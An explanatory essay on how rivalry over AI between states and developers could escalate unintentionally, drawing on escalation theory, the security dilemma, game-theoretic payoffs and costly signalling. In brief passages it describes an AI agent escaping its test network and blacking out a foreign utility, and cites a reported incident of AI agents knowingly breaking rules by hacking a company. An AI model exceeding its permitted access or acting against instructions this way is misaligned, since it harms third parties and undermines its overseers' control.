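# Unintended escalation in the competition over AI among states and developers

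## What is unintended escalation, and how could competition over AI produce it?

Unintended escalation occurs when a dispute becomes wider or more violent than the parties wanted. The idea took shape in the Cold War, when strategists worried that a conventional war in Europe could lead to a nuclear exchange that neither Washington nor Moscow had planned. It also applies to trade disputes, attacks on computer networks and, in the 2020s, competition over artificial intelligence (AI). Governments and AI companies respond to one another's actions and to guesses about one another's plans, mostly without any prior agreement. These responses could lead to a war, or a pace of AI development, that none of them would have chosen at the start.

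### Three forms of escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 monograph from the American research organisation RAND, provides the working definition of escalation used here: a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. The US Air Force had asked for the monograph after a war game in which escalation ran out of control and surprised both players and controllers. Because thresholds exist in people's minds, one side may cross a threshold that only the other recognises. During NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners chose cruise missiles for one strike simply because they suited the target. Serb leaders, who had not faced cruise missiles before in that war, saw their use as a major escalation.

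In deliberate escalation, an actor crosses a line more or less knowingly because it expects to gain, as Germany did when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. In a hypothetical AI example, a government hears that a rival's best laboratory is close to a much stronger model and bars its own companies from renting computing power to the rival. The government knows the rival will treat this as a grave step, but decides that delaying the model is worth angering the rival.

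Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side takes a deliberate action without expecting the other to see it as crossing a line. In *Inadvertent Escalation*, Posen (1992) developed the classic case from the military balance in Europe in the 1980s, arguing that conventional fighting could create pressure to use nuclear weapons. NATO forces would have attacked Soviet air-defence radars and hunted Soviet missile submarines, both sensible moves in a conventional war. Soviet leaders, less able to detect attacks and losing the weapons they relied on for retaliation, might then have feared a nuclear first strike and been tempted to use their own nuclear weapons before losing them. A decade earlier, in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, Posen (1982) had warned of pressures that push leaders towards decisions "they neither intend nor wish to make".

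Something close to this happened in Korea in late 1950, when United Nations forces pushed into North Korea. The Americans had considered whether China would intervene and decided it wouldn't. Chinese leaders had tried to convey that they would enter the war, but too subtly, and did not realise that Washington had missed the message. Two more years of fighting followed. Historians long assumed that Beijing's red line was the Yalu, the river on the Chinese border, but later work in Chinese records pointed to the 38th parallel, far to the south. A similar misreading could happen with AI if a government moved the computers that train its best model onto a military base to guard them against theft. A rival's analysts might mistake this for the start of a secret weapons programme, and the rival might put its cyber forces on alert.

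Accidental escalation starts with an event that nobody in authority ordered, such as a malfunction or a soldier misunderstanding or ignoring orders. On 24 August 1940, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. British aircraft raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to the German decision to begin bombing British cities in earnest. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools, could also cause an accident of this kind. A company might set an agent to probe the company's own network for weak points. If a wrong setting let the agent out onto the internet, it could shut down a control server at a foreign electric utility and cause a blackout. The foreign government could trace the blackout to the company's network, even though nobody had ordered an attack.

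The distinction between deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation matters because each calls for different remedies. A state deters deliberate escalation by threatening punishment or by making success look unlikely. Threats do little to prevent inadvertent escalation, because the other side does not know it is choosing whether to escalate. Learning the other side's red lines and explaining one's own helps more. To prevent accidental escalation, RAND recommends training, clear rules for military forces and reliable machines. These remedies can conflict, since measures that deter an opponent may make accidents more likely, and gestures that clear up misunderstandings may suggest a reluctance to fight.

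Real episodes also mix these forms. The bombing of 1940 began by mistake but continued deliberately. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, describes a third party that breaks into a state's nuclear command network under a false flag, so that the victim thinks a rival is preparing to strike. The trigger may soon stop mattering; *Back to the Brink*, a study by HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, points out that once a crisis has started, not losing becomes a goal in itself.

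The MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare, and that few conflicts in history broke out without policymakers' authorisation. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks wars start without a decision to fight. It is a weaker reply to Posen, because authorisation is the wrong test for his cases. Chinese leaders authorised their entry into the Korean War, but the Americans had not expected their own advance to bring it about.

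"Conflict" here includes war, sabotage (such as a cyberattack on a data centre) and economic retaliation (such as a ban on exports that the other side needs). Between companies, it also includes a milder outcome, in which each cuts the time it spends on safety work because the other might do the same, though both would rather keep it. Calling this escalation stretches the word. RAND accepts that trade disputes and arms races can escalate, but it left arms races out of its study because they run over long periods in which states have ample time to decide. The study's lessons therefore apply most directly to sabotage and military crises, and less directly to how fast companies build AI.

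### The players and their signals

The theory was made for governments, which control armies, export rules and spies, and can treat a loss of technological position as a threat to the state. Developers, the companies that build the most capable models, are less typical players. They answer to investors, who want growth, but also sell to governments, some of which want an edge over other governments. One company may therefore be a business, a military supplier and a national champion at the same time. AI agents, the third kind of player, have no foreign policy, but they act without a specific order for each step, and sometimes against their instructions. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see evidence of AI systems knowingly breaking rules in incidents such as the 2026 hack of the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

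The players deal with one another through signals and countermoves. A signal is an act or statement from which others infer a side's intentions or abilities, whether or not it was meant for them. A countermove is a step taken in response to a rival's step, or to one the player expects. A state can send a signal to a rival it wasn't thinking about. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Emerging Risks and Declining Norms in the Age of Technological Innovation* describes how a weapons programme aimed at one nuclear rival can alarm another, which then reacts.

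These exchanges are uncoordinated because each player chooses its steps separately, with no prior agreement on what the others will do or what a given step means. The players may still be in contact. The American and Chinese presidents discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, but both countries' companies kept choosing their own release dates. Neither country is coordinated internally, either. A trade ministry may tighten an export rule the same week a company announces a record-breaking model, for unrelated reasons, and an analyst abroad may mistake the two for a single campaign.

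A company's announcement is especially easy to mistake for state policy. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote of the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". An executive who writes this may be lobbying his own government, but a reader in Beijing could reasonably take it as a statement of US strategy. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme to reach human-level AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Readers abroad could easily miss that the commission only advises Congress and cannot commit the country to anything.

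Americans make the same mistake about China. Dario Amodei, who runs the developer Anthropic, warned in 2026 that "CCP-associated projects" would pull ahead if democracies slowed down too much. The phrase groups Chinese companies with the Chinese Communist Party. It may fit some of them, but it doesn't help anyone tell a company's decision from the party's. Zilan Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans also often mistake ambitions in Chinese policy papers for capabilities China already has.

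### What they are competing for

States and developers compete over AI partly for ordinary gains such as sales, productivity and better weapons. The fear of war comes mostly from artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, which may or may not arrive. AGI is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them, perhaps, as Rendall and colleagues put it, by as much as people exceed frogs or field mice. Definitions of AGI vary. Rendall and colleagues require it to match the most competent humans, while *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Some writers hold that AGI is already here. If a government announced "AGI must not be built in secret" as its red line, a rival could cross it without either government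 being sure that it had.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Many who expect superintelligence to provide such a lead expect it to come suddenly, as AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. The holder might then be able to locate an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile. Either ability could deprive the adversary of the nuclear deterrent that protects it today.

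There are serious doubts about this. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could thwart such schemes even if the other side had superintelligence, and that others think spies would soon erase any lead. CNAS points out that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence without sacrificing too much, and might fail. But escalation could still happen, because leaders who fear that a rival is about to gain such an advantage may be quick to act in a crisis, even if the fear is baseless.

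In late 2026 the United States leads in AI and China is close behind. According to Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI capabilities, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. Those data run to at least December 2025. A newer estimate, in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the gap at three to six months in September and suggests that it could widen to nine, partly because Washington has tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies. Volz and Metz (2026), in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*, report that both governments see the race as decisive for military, technological and economic strength, but they may want different things from it. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for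 Beijing but is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley, and Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

### Two routes to a conflict that nobody wanted

Research on the causes of war offers two explanations of how such a rivalry could go wrong. The first is misperception, in which one side is wrong about the other's strength, aims or red lines. The second is a commitment problem, in which a side can't be relied on to keep a promise, even if the two sides understand each other well. Johnson finds both in bargaining theories of war, which treat uncertainty, hidden information, shifts in power and commitment problems as causes of fighting.

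AI leaves a lot of room for misperception. Nobody can count AI capability the way inspectors count missiles, as Rendall and colleagues note, and the tests used instead are imprecise. Two governments could enter a confrontation each believing it has a 60 per cent chance of coming out ahead. Those chances add up to 120 per cent, so at least one government is mistaken, and it may find out only by fighting.

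The published figures for the American lead vary enough to allow such errors. In October 2026 China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) had given a similar figure in April, 2.7 per cent, from Stanford University's AI Index. But according to Tom's Hardware, the best public American model scores 65 on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis and the best Chinese one scores 47, which is 28 per cent lower. Different tests and dates may explain much of the variation, but an official who has seen only one of these numbers will have a poor idea of what officials on the other side believe.

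Figures can also be misreported when they are repeated. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured the lag of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in cyber skills alone, but Tom's Hardware appears to repeat the figure as a gap in overall capability. Impressions can also differ from what evaluations show. Qian observes that evaluations kept placing Chinese models behind American ones over the past year, while people in Washington kept talking as though China were catching up or about to win. Misperception is most dangerous where a step taken for safety looks like preparation for attack, a situation that theorists call the security dilemma.

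Better information would help with all of that, but it would not solve the problem of promises that cannot be enforced. A state that is a year away from superintelligence might promise its rival never to use it against them. The rival may believe the promise is sincere, but also know that in a year it will have no means of holding that government, or the next one, to its word. So it may strike at the programme now, while it still can. Neither side has misread the other, and both would have preferred a deal that bound them. Companies can face a smaller version of this problem when two developers each know that the other wants to slow down, but still do not trust a private promise to do so.

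A strike of that sort would be deliberate escalation. It belongs under unintended escalation only because both sides would have preferred a binding agreement, had one been available. The difference matters for policy because a hotline can correct a false alarm but cannot ensure that a future government keeps a promise made today. In practice, misjudgment and the inability to make binding promises occur together. The rival's decision to strike depends on its estimate that superintelligence is one year away. If it is actually ten years away, the rival has gone to war years before anyone could have broken the promise.

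## How can two sides that both prefer peace drive each other into conflict?

Two governments can both want peace and still arm against each other, because neither can be sure what the other wants and no higher authority will protect the one that guesses wrong. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, called this the security dilemma. Groups without a common government fear attack and domination, so they gather power to protect themselves. Their neighbours then feel less safe and prepare for the worst. Since no group ever feels entirely secure, each keeps gathering power in response to the others.

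*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) compares national security with safety at home. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening anyone but burglars, but states can rarely protect themselves so harmlessly. Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and such a navy could also raid coasts and cut off other countries' trade. Between the world wars, Ramsay MacDonald told the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. He may well have meant it, but British ships could do the same damage whatever Britain's intentions were.

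An AI model that finds security holes in software creates a similar problem. A government might want one so that it can fix the software in its hospitals and power stations before criminals break in. But the same model could also find holes in a rival's power stations, and the rival can see only what the model is able to do, not why the government bought it.

### When the dilemma is severe

*The Security Dilemma Revisited* points out that the danger varies a good deal by place and period, even though states always lack a common government. Jervis attributed the variation to whether attack is easier than defence and whether observers can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

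He defines attack as having the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. This depends partly on money and timing. If a dollar of defence cancels more than a dollar of attacking power, each side can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one, and the arms race dies down. If the side that strikes first gains a lot, a crisis pushes even peaceful governments towards attack.

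Telling the two kinds of preparation apart matters because it lets peaceful states recognise one another. A country with forts, fixed guns and a small army to man them is not much of a menace to its neighbours. If it starts buying heavy mobile artillery, they get a warning. Jervis combined the two conditions into four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
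| **Preparations look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states have to arm and act like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but both sides can be fairly safe |
| **Preparations look different** | Aggression is possible, but peaceful states can arm differently and get warning of it | Doubly stable |

Peaceful and hostile uses of data centres, chips and models are mostly hard to tell apart from outside. A data centre that trains a chatbot looks much like one that trains a system for planning air raids. The same chips can do both jobs, and the operator can switch from one to the other without moving any equipment. Jervis observed that new transport links alarm other states more when they have no commercial value, because their only use is then military. Almost every large data centre has some commercial value, so a rival can neither treat it as proof of hostility nor rule hostility out.

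Some measures, such as backup systems and manual controls at power stations, are easier to classify because they protect a country without threatening anyone. A missile defence also protects a country, but it weakens a rival's nuclear deterrent. A state might study how to find submarines only to learn whether its own are safe, but observers could not be sure of its motive. The same would be true of AI research on tracking submarines.

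Whether AI makes attack easier is less settled. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who expect it to help attackers, for instance by enabling new biological weapons, but note that it could also improve cyber defence. James Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike are another reason to think AI may favour defence. Johnson adds that when a military depends on a resource its adversary can disrupt, both sides have a reason to strike first. He calls this the capability/vulnerability paradox. A country whose armed forces ran on a handful of data centres would be powerful but easy to cripple. Its rival might want to knock the centres out early, and the country might want to use them while they still worked.

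Leaders act on their beliefs about how easy conquest is, and those beliefs may be wrong. Van Evera argues that war is more likely when conquest is easy. He regards illusions of easy conquest as an urgent problem in their own right, but finds no ready way to control them because their causes are obscure. A belief that superintelligence will let the winner take everything could work as such an illusion.

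### How much trust is enough?

Jervis used Rousseau's story of a stag hunt to show how peaceful intentions can fail. A group of hunters can trap a stag and eat well if everyone stays at his post. If one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each prefers stag to rabbit, but a hunter who suspects someone else will run has a reason to run first.

Suppose two governments, A and B, each choose between holding back on a risky kind of AI and racing to build it. The payoffs below are invented, with A's first in each pair.

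| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both governments like mutual restraint best, so it is worth 4 to each. Racing alone is worth 3, because it brings an advantage but also the dangers of a system built in a hurry. The worst result for either is to hold back while the other races.

Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back. A's expected payoff is 4*p* if it holds back too and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, if it races. Holding back is better only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must be greater than two-thirds. If *p* is 60 per cent, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing is worth 2.6. If *p* is 70 per cent, holding back is worth 2.8 and racing is worth 2.7.

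So a government can think that its rival will probably hold back and still be right to race. If both race, each gets 2 when it could have had 4, and each can cite the other's racing as proof that it chose correctly. Even if A is certain that B is peaceful, A should race if it learns that B is only 60 per cent sure that A is peaceful, because it should then expect B to race.

Changing any one of the four payoffs by a single point in favor of restraint lowers the required confidence from two-thirds to a half. For example, mutual restraint could be worth 5 if the two sides shared medical discoveries, and being left behind could be worth 1 rather than 0 if the leader couldn't do much with its lead. The required confidence also falls to a half if racing alone is worth only 2, or if both sides racing is worth only 1 to each.

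The prospect of a decisive strategic advantage has the opposite effect. If being left behind were worth −10, A would need to be more than 92 per cent confident. If racing alone were worth 5, no degree of confidence would be enough, because each side would do better by racing whatever the other did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Formal models of AI races specify such payoffs in more detail, but their results still depend heavily on how bad it is to come second.

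Americans had a version of this argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to remain safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Supporters thought catastrophe would become "all but certain" if the Soviets had the bomb first. The two camps could have agreed about Soviet intentions and still reached opposite conclusions, because they differed on how dangerous falling behind would be.

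Governments sometimes fail to consider mutual restraint. Jervis found a British army memo from 1903 on whether to extend a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it favoured building. It did not consider what would happen if neither did.

### The same fear with less time

In a race over months or years, each side can watch the other and adjust, but a surprise attack leaves no chance to do so. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether a small fear of attack could grow as each side considered what the other feared. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) illustrates the problem with an armed householder who meets an armed burglar. Even if neither wants to shoot, each has to consider that the other might shoot in self-defence.

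His worked example gives each side 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one, and 0 if both attack together. Each side also has a known chance of attacking when it shouldn't, for example through madness or a malfunction. If that chance is 20 per cent on both sides, they still wait, but peace is worth only 0.64 to each because either might attack by mistake. If one side's chance rises to 50 per cent, the other no longer gains by waiting, and above that level it does better to attack. The unreliable side can work this out, so it attacks too. The rise from 49 to 50 per cent is therefore enough to lose both sides all the value that peace still had.

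Schelling had expected fear to multiply gradually, but between rational players it doesn't. Either the original risk is enough to make one side attack, or it isn't and each side's fear of the other's fear adds nothing. His rule for finding the threshold also explains the two-thirds in the AI game. A player should compare the loss from mistakenly attacking with the loss from mistakenly holding back. In the AI game, a player who races by mistake loses 1 point (3 instead of 4), and one who holds back by mistake loses 2 (0 instead of 2). Restraint therefore makes sense only while the odds that the other side will race are below 1 to 2, or a one-third chance.

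Fear does build up gradually when people are nervous. The householder's hand shakes, the burglar sees it and grows more frightened, and the householder becomes more likely to fire without deciding to. Schelling found that a committee can behave similarly. If some members need less evidence than others before they vote to attack, each increase in the apparent danger adds a few votes, which increases the danger for the other side. Governments are more like nervous committees than calculating machines, so Schelling's reassuring result may not apply to them.

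A defence ministry might face this problem if it saw signs of a cyberattack on the data centre that ran its air defences. It could lose the means to respond if it waited and the attack was real, but it would have started the fight if it struck and the signs were a false alarm. Such a strike would be pre-emptive, meaning that it responded to an attack the ministry believed to be imminent. Johnson expects digital warfare to leave less time for such decisions and fewer chances to de-escalate.

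Schelling suggests, as one remedy, that a state may benefit from visibly reducing its own ability to achieve surprise, or even from buying its enemy a better warning system. He compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business.

### Is the rival frightened or aggressive?

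A government that understands all this still has to decide how to treat a particular rival. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two models of how conflicts grow. In the deterrence model, the rival is an aggressor looking for weakness, so the danger is failing to stand firm. In the spiral model, the rival is afraid, and standing firm can frighten it further. An export ban might deter an aggressor, but it might also convince a frightened government that its fears were justified and lead it to build AI faster.

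Misjudging a rival's motives can be disastrous in either direction. In the 1930s, many in Britain thought the First World War had been an avoidable mistake, and they took Hitler for an insecure leader with limited grievances. Jervis thought their policy of conciliation would have suited a Germany content with its position, but with the Germany that existed, it "helped destroy Europe". But a state that arms heavily may only be insecure, in which case it will reduce its arms if others conciliate it and build more if they confront it.

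People who overlook the security dilemma are likely to mistake defensive states for aggressors. They assume the other side knows they are peaceful, so they take its objections as a sign of guilt. In 1949 a senator asked Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, whether only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty that created NATO. Acheson agreed, and quoted the Bible: "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." By that reasoning, if the Soviet government had objected out of fear, its objection would have looked like an admission of guilt. Opinion later shifted, and by the 1970s, 36 per cent of American military officers thought Soviet motives were mainly defensive.

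In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Andrew Kydd models each side as starting with an estimate of how likely the other is to prefer cooperation. After each move by its rival, a side revises that estimate by comparing how likely a peaceful rival and an aggressive one would have been to make the same move.

For example, a government might be 70 per cent sure that its rival is peaceful when the rival builds a huge, heavily guarded data centre. Suppose 60 per cent of peaceful rivals would build one out of caution, and 90 per cent of aggressive rivals would build one too. Out of 100 possible rivals, 42 would be peaceful and build, and 27 would be aggressive and build. The chance that this rival is peaceful has fallen to 42 out of 69, or about 61 per cent. If aggressive rivals always race, the chance that this one will hold back is at most 61 per cent, which is too low for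 the government to hold back in the game above. If the rival had not built the data centre, the government's estimate that it is peaceful would have risen to about 90 per cent.

The government's estimate depends heavily on how likely it thinks a peaceful rival is to build. Acheson's error was, in effect, to set this likelihood too low. If the government assumed that 20 per cent of peaceful rivals would build, its estimate would fall to 34 per cent on the same evidence. If it thought both kinds of rival were equally likely to build, it would learn nothing from the data centre and its original opinion would stand. This may often be true of AI, because commercial demand gives everyone a reason to build. The government can learn much more from costly signals, which an aggressor would lose too much by copying.

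Kydd's approach also limits how much the spiral model can explain. Governments that learn sensibly will more often move towards the truth than away from it. Two peaceful states can still come to distrust each other after a run of ambiguous moves, but long-standing mistrust is some evidence that at least one of them deserves it. In the case of AI, it is disputed whether China is racing at all. If the US government assumed that every Chinese step was a reaction out of fear, it could be as wrong as if it assumed that every step was a bid for dominance.

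### Did anyone want the war of 1914?

The First World War is the classic test of these ideas. Austria-Hungary went to war with Serbia a month after the heir to the Austrian throne was murdered. Russia mobilised its army, and Germany, whose war plan depended on beating France before turning to Russia, declared war on both. In one common account, the mobilisation plans made it too dangerous for the other armies to wait once one began to move, so governments that might have settled the dispute ran out of time.

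Jervis emphasised what leaders believed about attack. Bismarck's wars had been short and the winner had lost little, and most decision-makers expected the next war to be the same. Both sides also thought that whoever moved first could push far enough into enemy territory to disrupt the other's mobilisation. Trenches and machine guns soon proved them wrong. Jervis argued that if they had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches rather than into enemy territory. Scholars disagree about why leaders had such faith in attack. A Belfer Center collection includes essays by Van Evera and Jack Snyder on a "cult of the offensive" and one by Scott Sagan that gives more weight to the needs of allies.

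The navies provide a useful comparison. Everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal fortifications made attacking a fleet in its harbour hopeless, so each navy began the war by preparing to defend itself. The governments and the quarrel were the same as on land, but nobody saw an advantage in striking first at sea, so nobody rushed to. Armies and navies also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

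The German historian Fritz Fischer rejected the idea that Germany had slid into war. In *Germany's Aims in the First World War* (1961) and later work, he argued that leaders in Berlin encouraged Austria-Hungary knowing that a European war might follow, and accepted the risk because they wanted to make Germany a world power. Marc Trachtenberg, in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990), disputed the claim about mobilisation plans. He argued that political leaders understood that general mobilisation would lead to war, and that Russia's leaders chose it because they had come to think war was unavoidable.

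Trachtenberg's argument seriously weakens the claim that plans ran out of control, but it weakens the security dilemma explanation less, because ministers who mobilise when they think war is coming anyway are behaving like Schelling's players once the risk has passed the critical level. Fischer's argument is a more serious challenge to the security dilemma, which requires both sides to prefer peace. If Berlin wanted expansion enough to risk a European war, reassurance would probably have failed, and the deterrence model fits better.

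Jervis thought it was partly misleading to ask whether Germany wanted expansion or safety, because attacking seemed to have such an advantage that war looked like the best way to get either. But he accepted that Germany's own poor policy explains much of what happened. He also admitted that his theory could not easily explain how the same powers, under much the same pressures, had got through several earlier crises without fighting. The belief that attacking had the advantage probably made the July crisis harder to stop, but it is not enough to show that war came against everyone's wishes.

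### How many wars start inadvertently?

The MIT essay *Wars Are Not Accidents* makes the wider objection that leaders authorise nearly all wars. In the two-thirds game, though, both governments stay in control. They weigh the options and choose to race, but regret that the other gave them no better choice. A count of authorised wars can't show how many began this way. To find out, historians would have to establish that both sides really preferred peace, which is hard when almost every government claims to have wanted it.

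Leaders can also choose a crisis without choosing the war that follows. Schelling thought that false alarms, panic and misread intentions become more dangerous as tension rises. A government might raise tension on purpose to pressure a rival, and so accept a small chance of a war that neither side would fully control. If that war follows, ministers will have approved some of the steps leading to it, but it may still be a war that neither government would have chosen at the start.

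Looking only at wars that happened also leaves out the near misses. Schelling compared a government that survives such a crisis to someone who survives a round of Russian roulette, who has no reason to conclude that the game is safe. If each crisis carried a one-in-twenty chance of war, the chance of getting through ten crises without a war would be about 60 per cent, so a peaceful record over ten crises is only weak evidence that the risk was low. The record would look the same if there had been no risk, so historians have to examine individual cases such as Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations to attack.

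The history of how wars begin covers only part of the problem with AI, because two sides that race for lack of trust can end up with the worse result without fighting. War would require a much bigger step. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that still looks harmless. They think the risk would be greater if one side's leading AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

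## Why are warnings and reassurances misread?

Frightened and aggressive governments can both say that their AI programmes are defensive. Both want their rivals to relax, so a rival learns very little from the statement. Theorists call such a statement cheap talk, because a government can make it just as easily whether it is true or false. Warnings have the same weakness, because a government that would not retaliate for sabotage of its data centres can still threaten to, hoping that nobody tests the threat.

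Cheap talk is more useful when neither side would gain by lying. If a company's AI agent accidentally gets loose in a foreign power grid, both governments probably want to stop it, so each can believe most of what the other says about the agent's location. Talk is also somewhat informative when it stays the same for years. Patell and Guest (2026) think in *Demonstrating Restraint* that officials who keep emphasising the same goals give foreign governments some evidence of what they want, though the evidence is noisy.

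### How far should a belief move?

Kydd's method of revising an estimate can also show how informative different kinds of evidence are. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival is planning a bid for dominance through AI, and then sees it building data centres on a huge scale. In this example, 90 per cent of rivals with such a plan would build this much, and so would 60 per cent of those without one. Out of 100 possible rivals, 18 would have the plan and build, and 48 would build without it. The chance that this rival is planning a bid is now 18 out of 66, or about 27 per cent.

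A leaked directive ordering officials to prepare for AI dominance would be much stronger evidence of a plan than the data centres are. It is nine times as likely to be seen if the rival has a plan as if it doesn't, while the data centres are only one and a half times as likely. This assumes the government would see such a leak 90 per cent of the time when a plan exists and 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't. Among 100 rivals, 20 of them with a plan, it would then see leaks from 18 with a plan and 8 without, so a leak would raise the chance of a plan from 20 per cent to about 69 per cent. Rivals with and without a plan are about equally likely to say "our programme is peaceful", so that statement leaves the estimate at about 20 per cent.

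Secret directives don't usually leak, so 90 per cent is generous. If the figures were 9 per cent and 1 per cent, a leak would still raise the government's estimate to 69 per cent, because the ratio is the same. But the absence of a leak would lower the estimate only to about 19 per cent, compared with under 3 per cent using the original figures, so the government would have almost as much reason to worry as before.

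Two mistakes are common. One is to forget that a third party could have forged the directive. If forgeries meant that a directive would turn up 40 per cent of the time even when the rival was innocent, the estimate would rise only to 36 per cent. The other is to assume that everyone who sees the evidence will agree about it. The same genuine leak that raised one official's estimate to 69 per cent would raise a colleague's to 90 per cent if the colleague had started at 50. Both would have reasoned correctly, but they may disagree about whether to prepare for war.

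### Four ways to make a signal expensive

To convince a rival that it is sincere, a government can do something that an insincere government would find too costly to copy. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways to do this. A leader can tie his hands, so that he incurs a cost later if he doesn't follow through, or sink costs by incurring them immediately. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noted that these differ in when the cost is incurred and in whether it depends on what the sender does next. Two other combinations are therefore possible. Instalment costs come later whatever the sender does, and reducible costs are incurred immediately but depend on what the sender does next.

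Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner first applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The examples in the table are theirs.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does it matter whether the sender keeps its word? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building large facilities for testing AI systems |
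| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | Publicly promising to test AI models |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Keeping continuous accounts of how data centres use AI chips |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it recovers costs if it keeps its word | Investing in AI models whose workings people can interpret |

For example, a government might promise to test every powerful model before its armed forces use it. Suppose that being believed is worth 10 to a government that means it, but only 4 to one that plans to break the promise within a year, because it will soon lose the trust it gained. If building a test site costs 5, the sincere government gains 5 overall and the insincere one loses 1. Only the sincere government should build the site, so a rival that sees it has good reason to believe the promise.

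With tied hands, the government loses 5 only if it breaks its promise. The insincere government still ends up 1 behind, but the sincere one loses nothing and keeps the full 10. With reducible costs, the government loses 5 immediately and recovers it by keeping its word. Research that makes models easier to interpret could work this way, because it makes later testing cheaper, which benefits only a government that tests.

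Instalments are harder to trust. If the government is supposed to pay 1 a year for five years, an insincere one can pay once, break its promise and stop paying, which leaves it 3 ahead. Quek points out that a sender may need some other way to commit itself just to guarantee that it will keep paying.

These sums work only because the insincere government has less to gain from being believed than a sincere one. It could have more to gain if a few quiet years would let it win a decisive strategic advantage, and Patell and Guest conclude that sunk costs would then be weak evidence of restraint. Some of CSET's examples may also be less informative than their price suggests, since an aggressive military might build a test site anyway to make sure its AI weapons work.

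A promise can also be conditional. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each reserved the right to relax their safeguards if other companies did so. This may be sensible for a company that fears being undercut, but rivals can't treat the promise as firm. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls a related weakness fakeability, meaning how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it implies. For example, a company can promise to test its models and then test them badly.

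Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in 2017. Each person read about a country that threatened war unless another withdrew from a piece of territory. The threat's past or future cost to the country was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale up to 10. People then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. With sunk costs, the average rating was 3.42 at a cost of 0, 2.99 at 2 and 4.27 at 10. Tied hands and instalments showed the same pattern, in which a threat with a cost of 2 was no more convincing than one with no cost. Only reducible costs raised the rating at each step, from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95.

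So a half-hearted signal may be wasted. A government that responded to the hacking of an AI laboratory by cancelling a few visas as a first warning might only persuade the other side that it was reluctant to do more. The experiments also suggest that cheap talk has some value, since 54 per cent of the people who read about a free threat in the sunk-cost experiment found it credible. But the ratings for free threats ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 across the four experiments, even though the threats were equally free in all of them. The wording evidently influenced people, so comparisons between the four kinds of cost are less reliable than comparisons within each.

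One of Quek's historical examples comes from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Khrushchev received the report just before he wrote to propose a peaceful settlement. Preparing hospitals is a reducible cost, because it is mostly wasted if there is no war but saves lives if there is one. Because it also did little to improve America's chances of winning, it showed that Washington was serious without worsening the Soviet military position.

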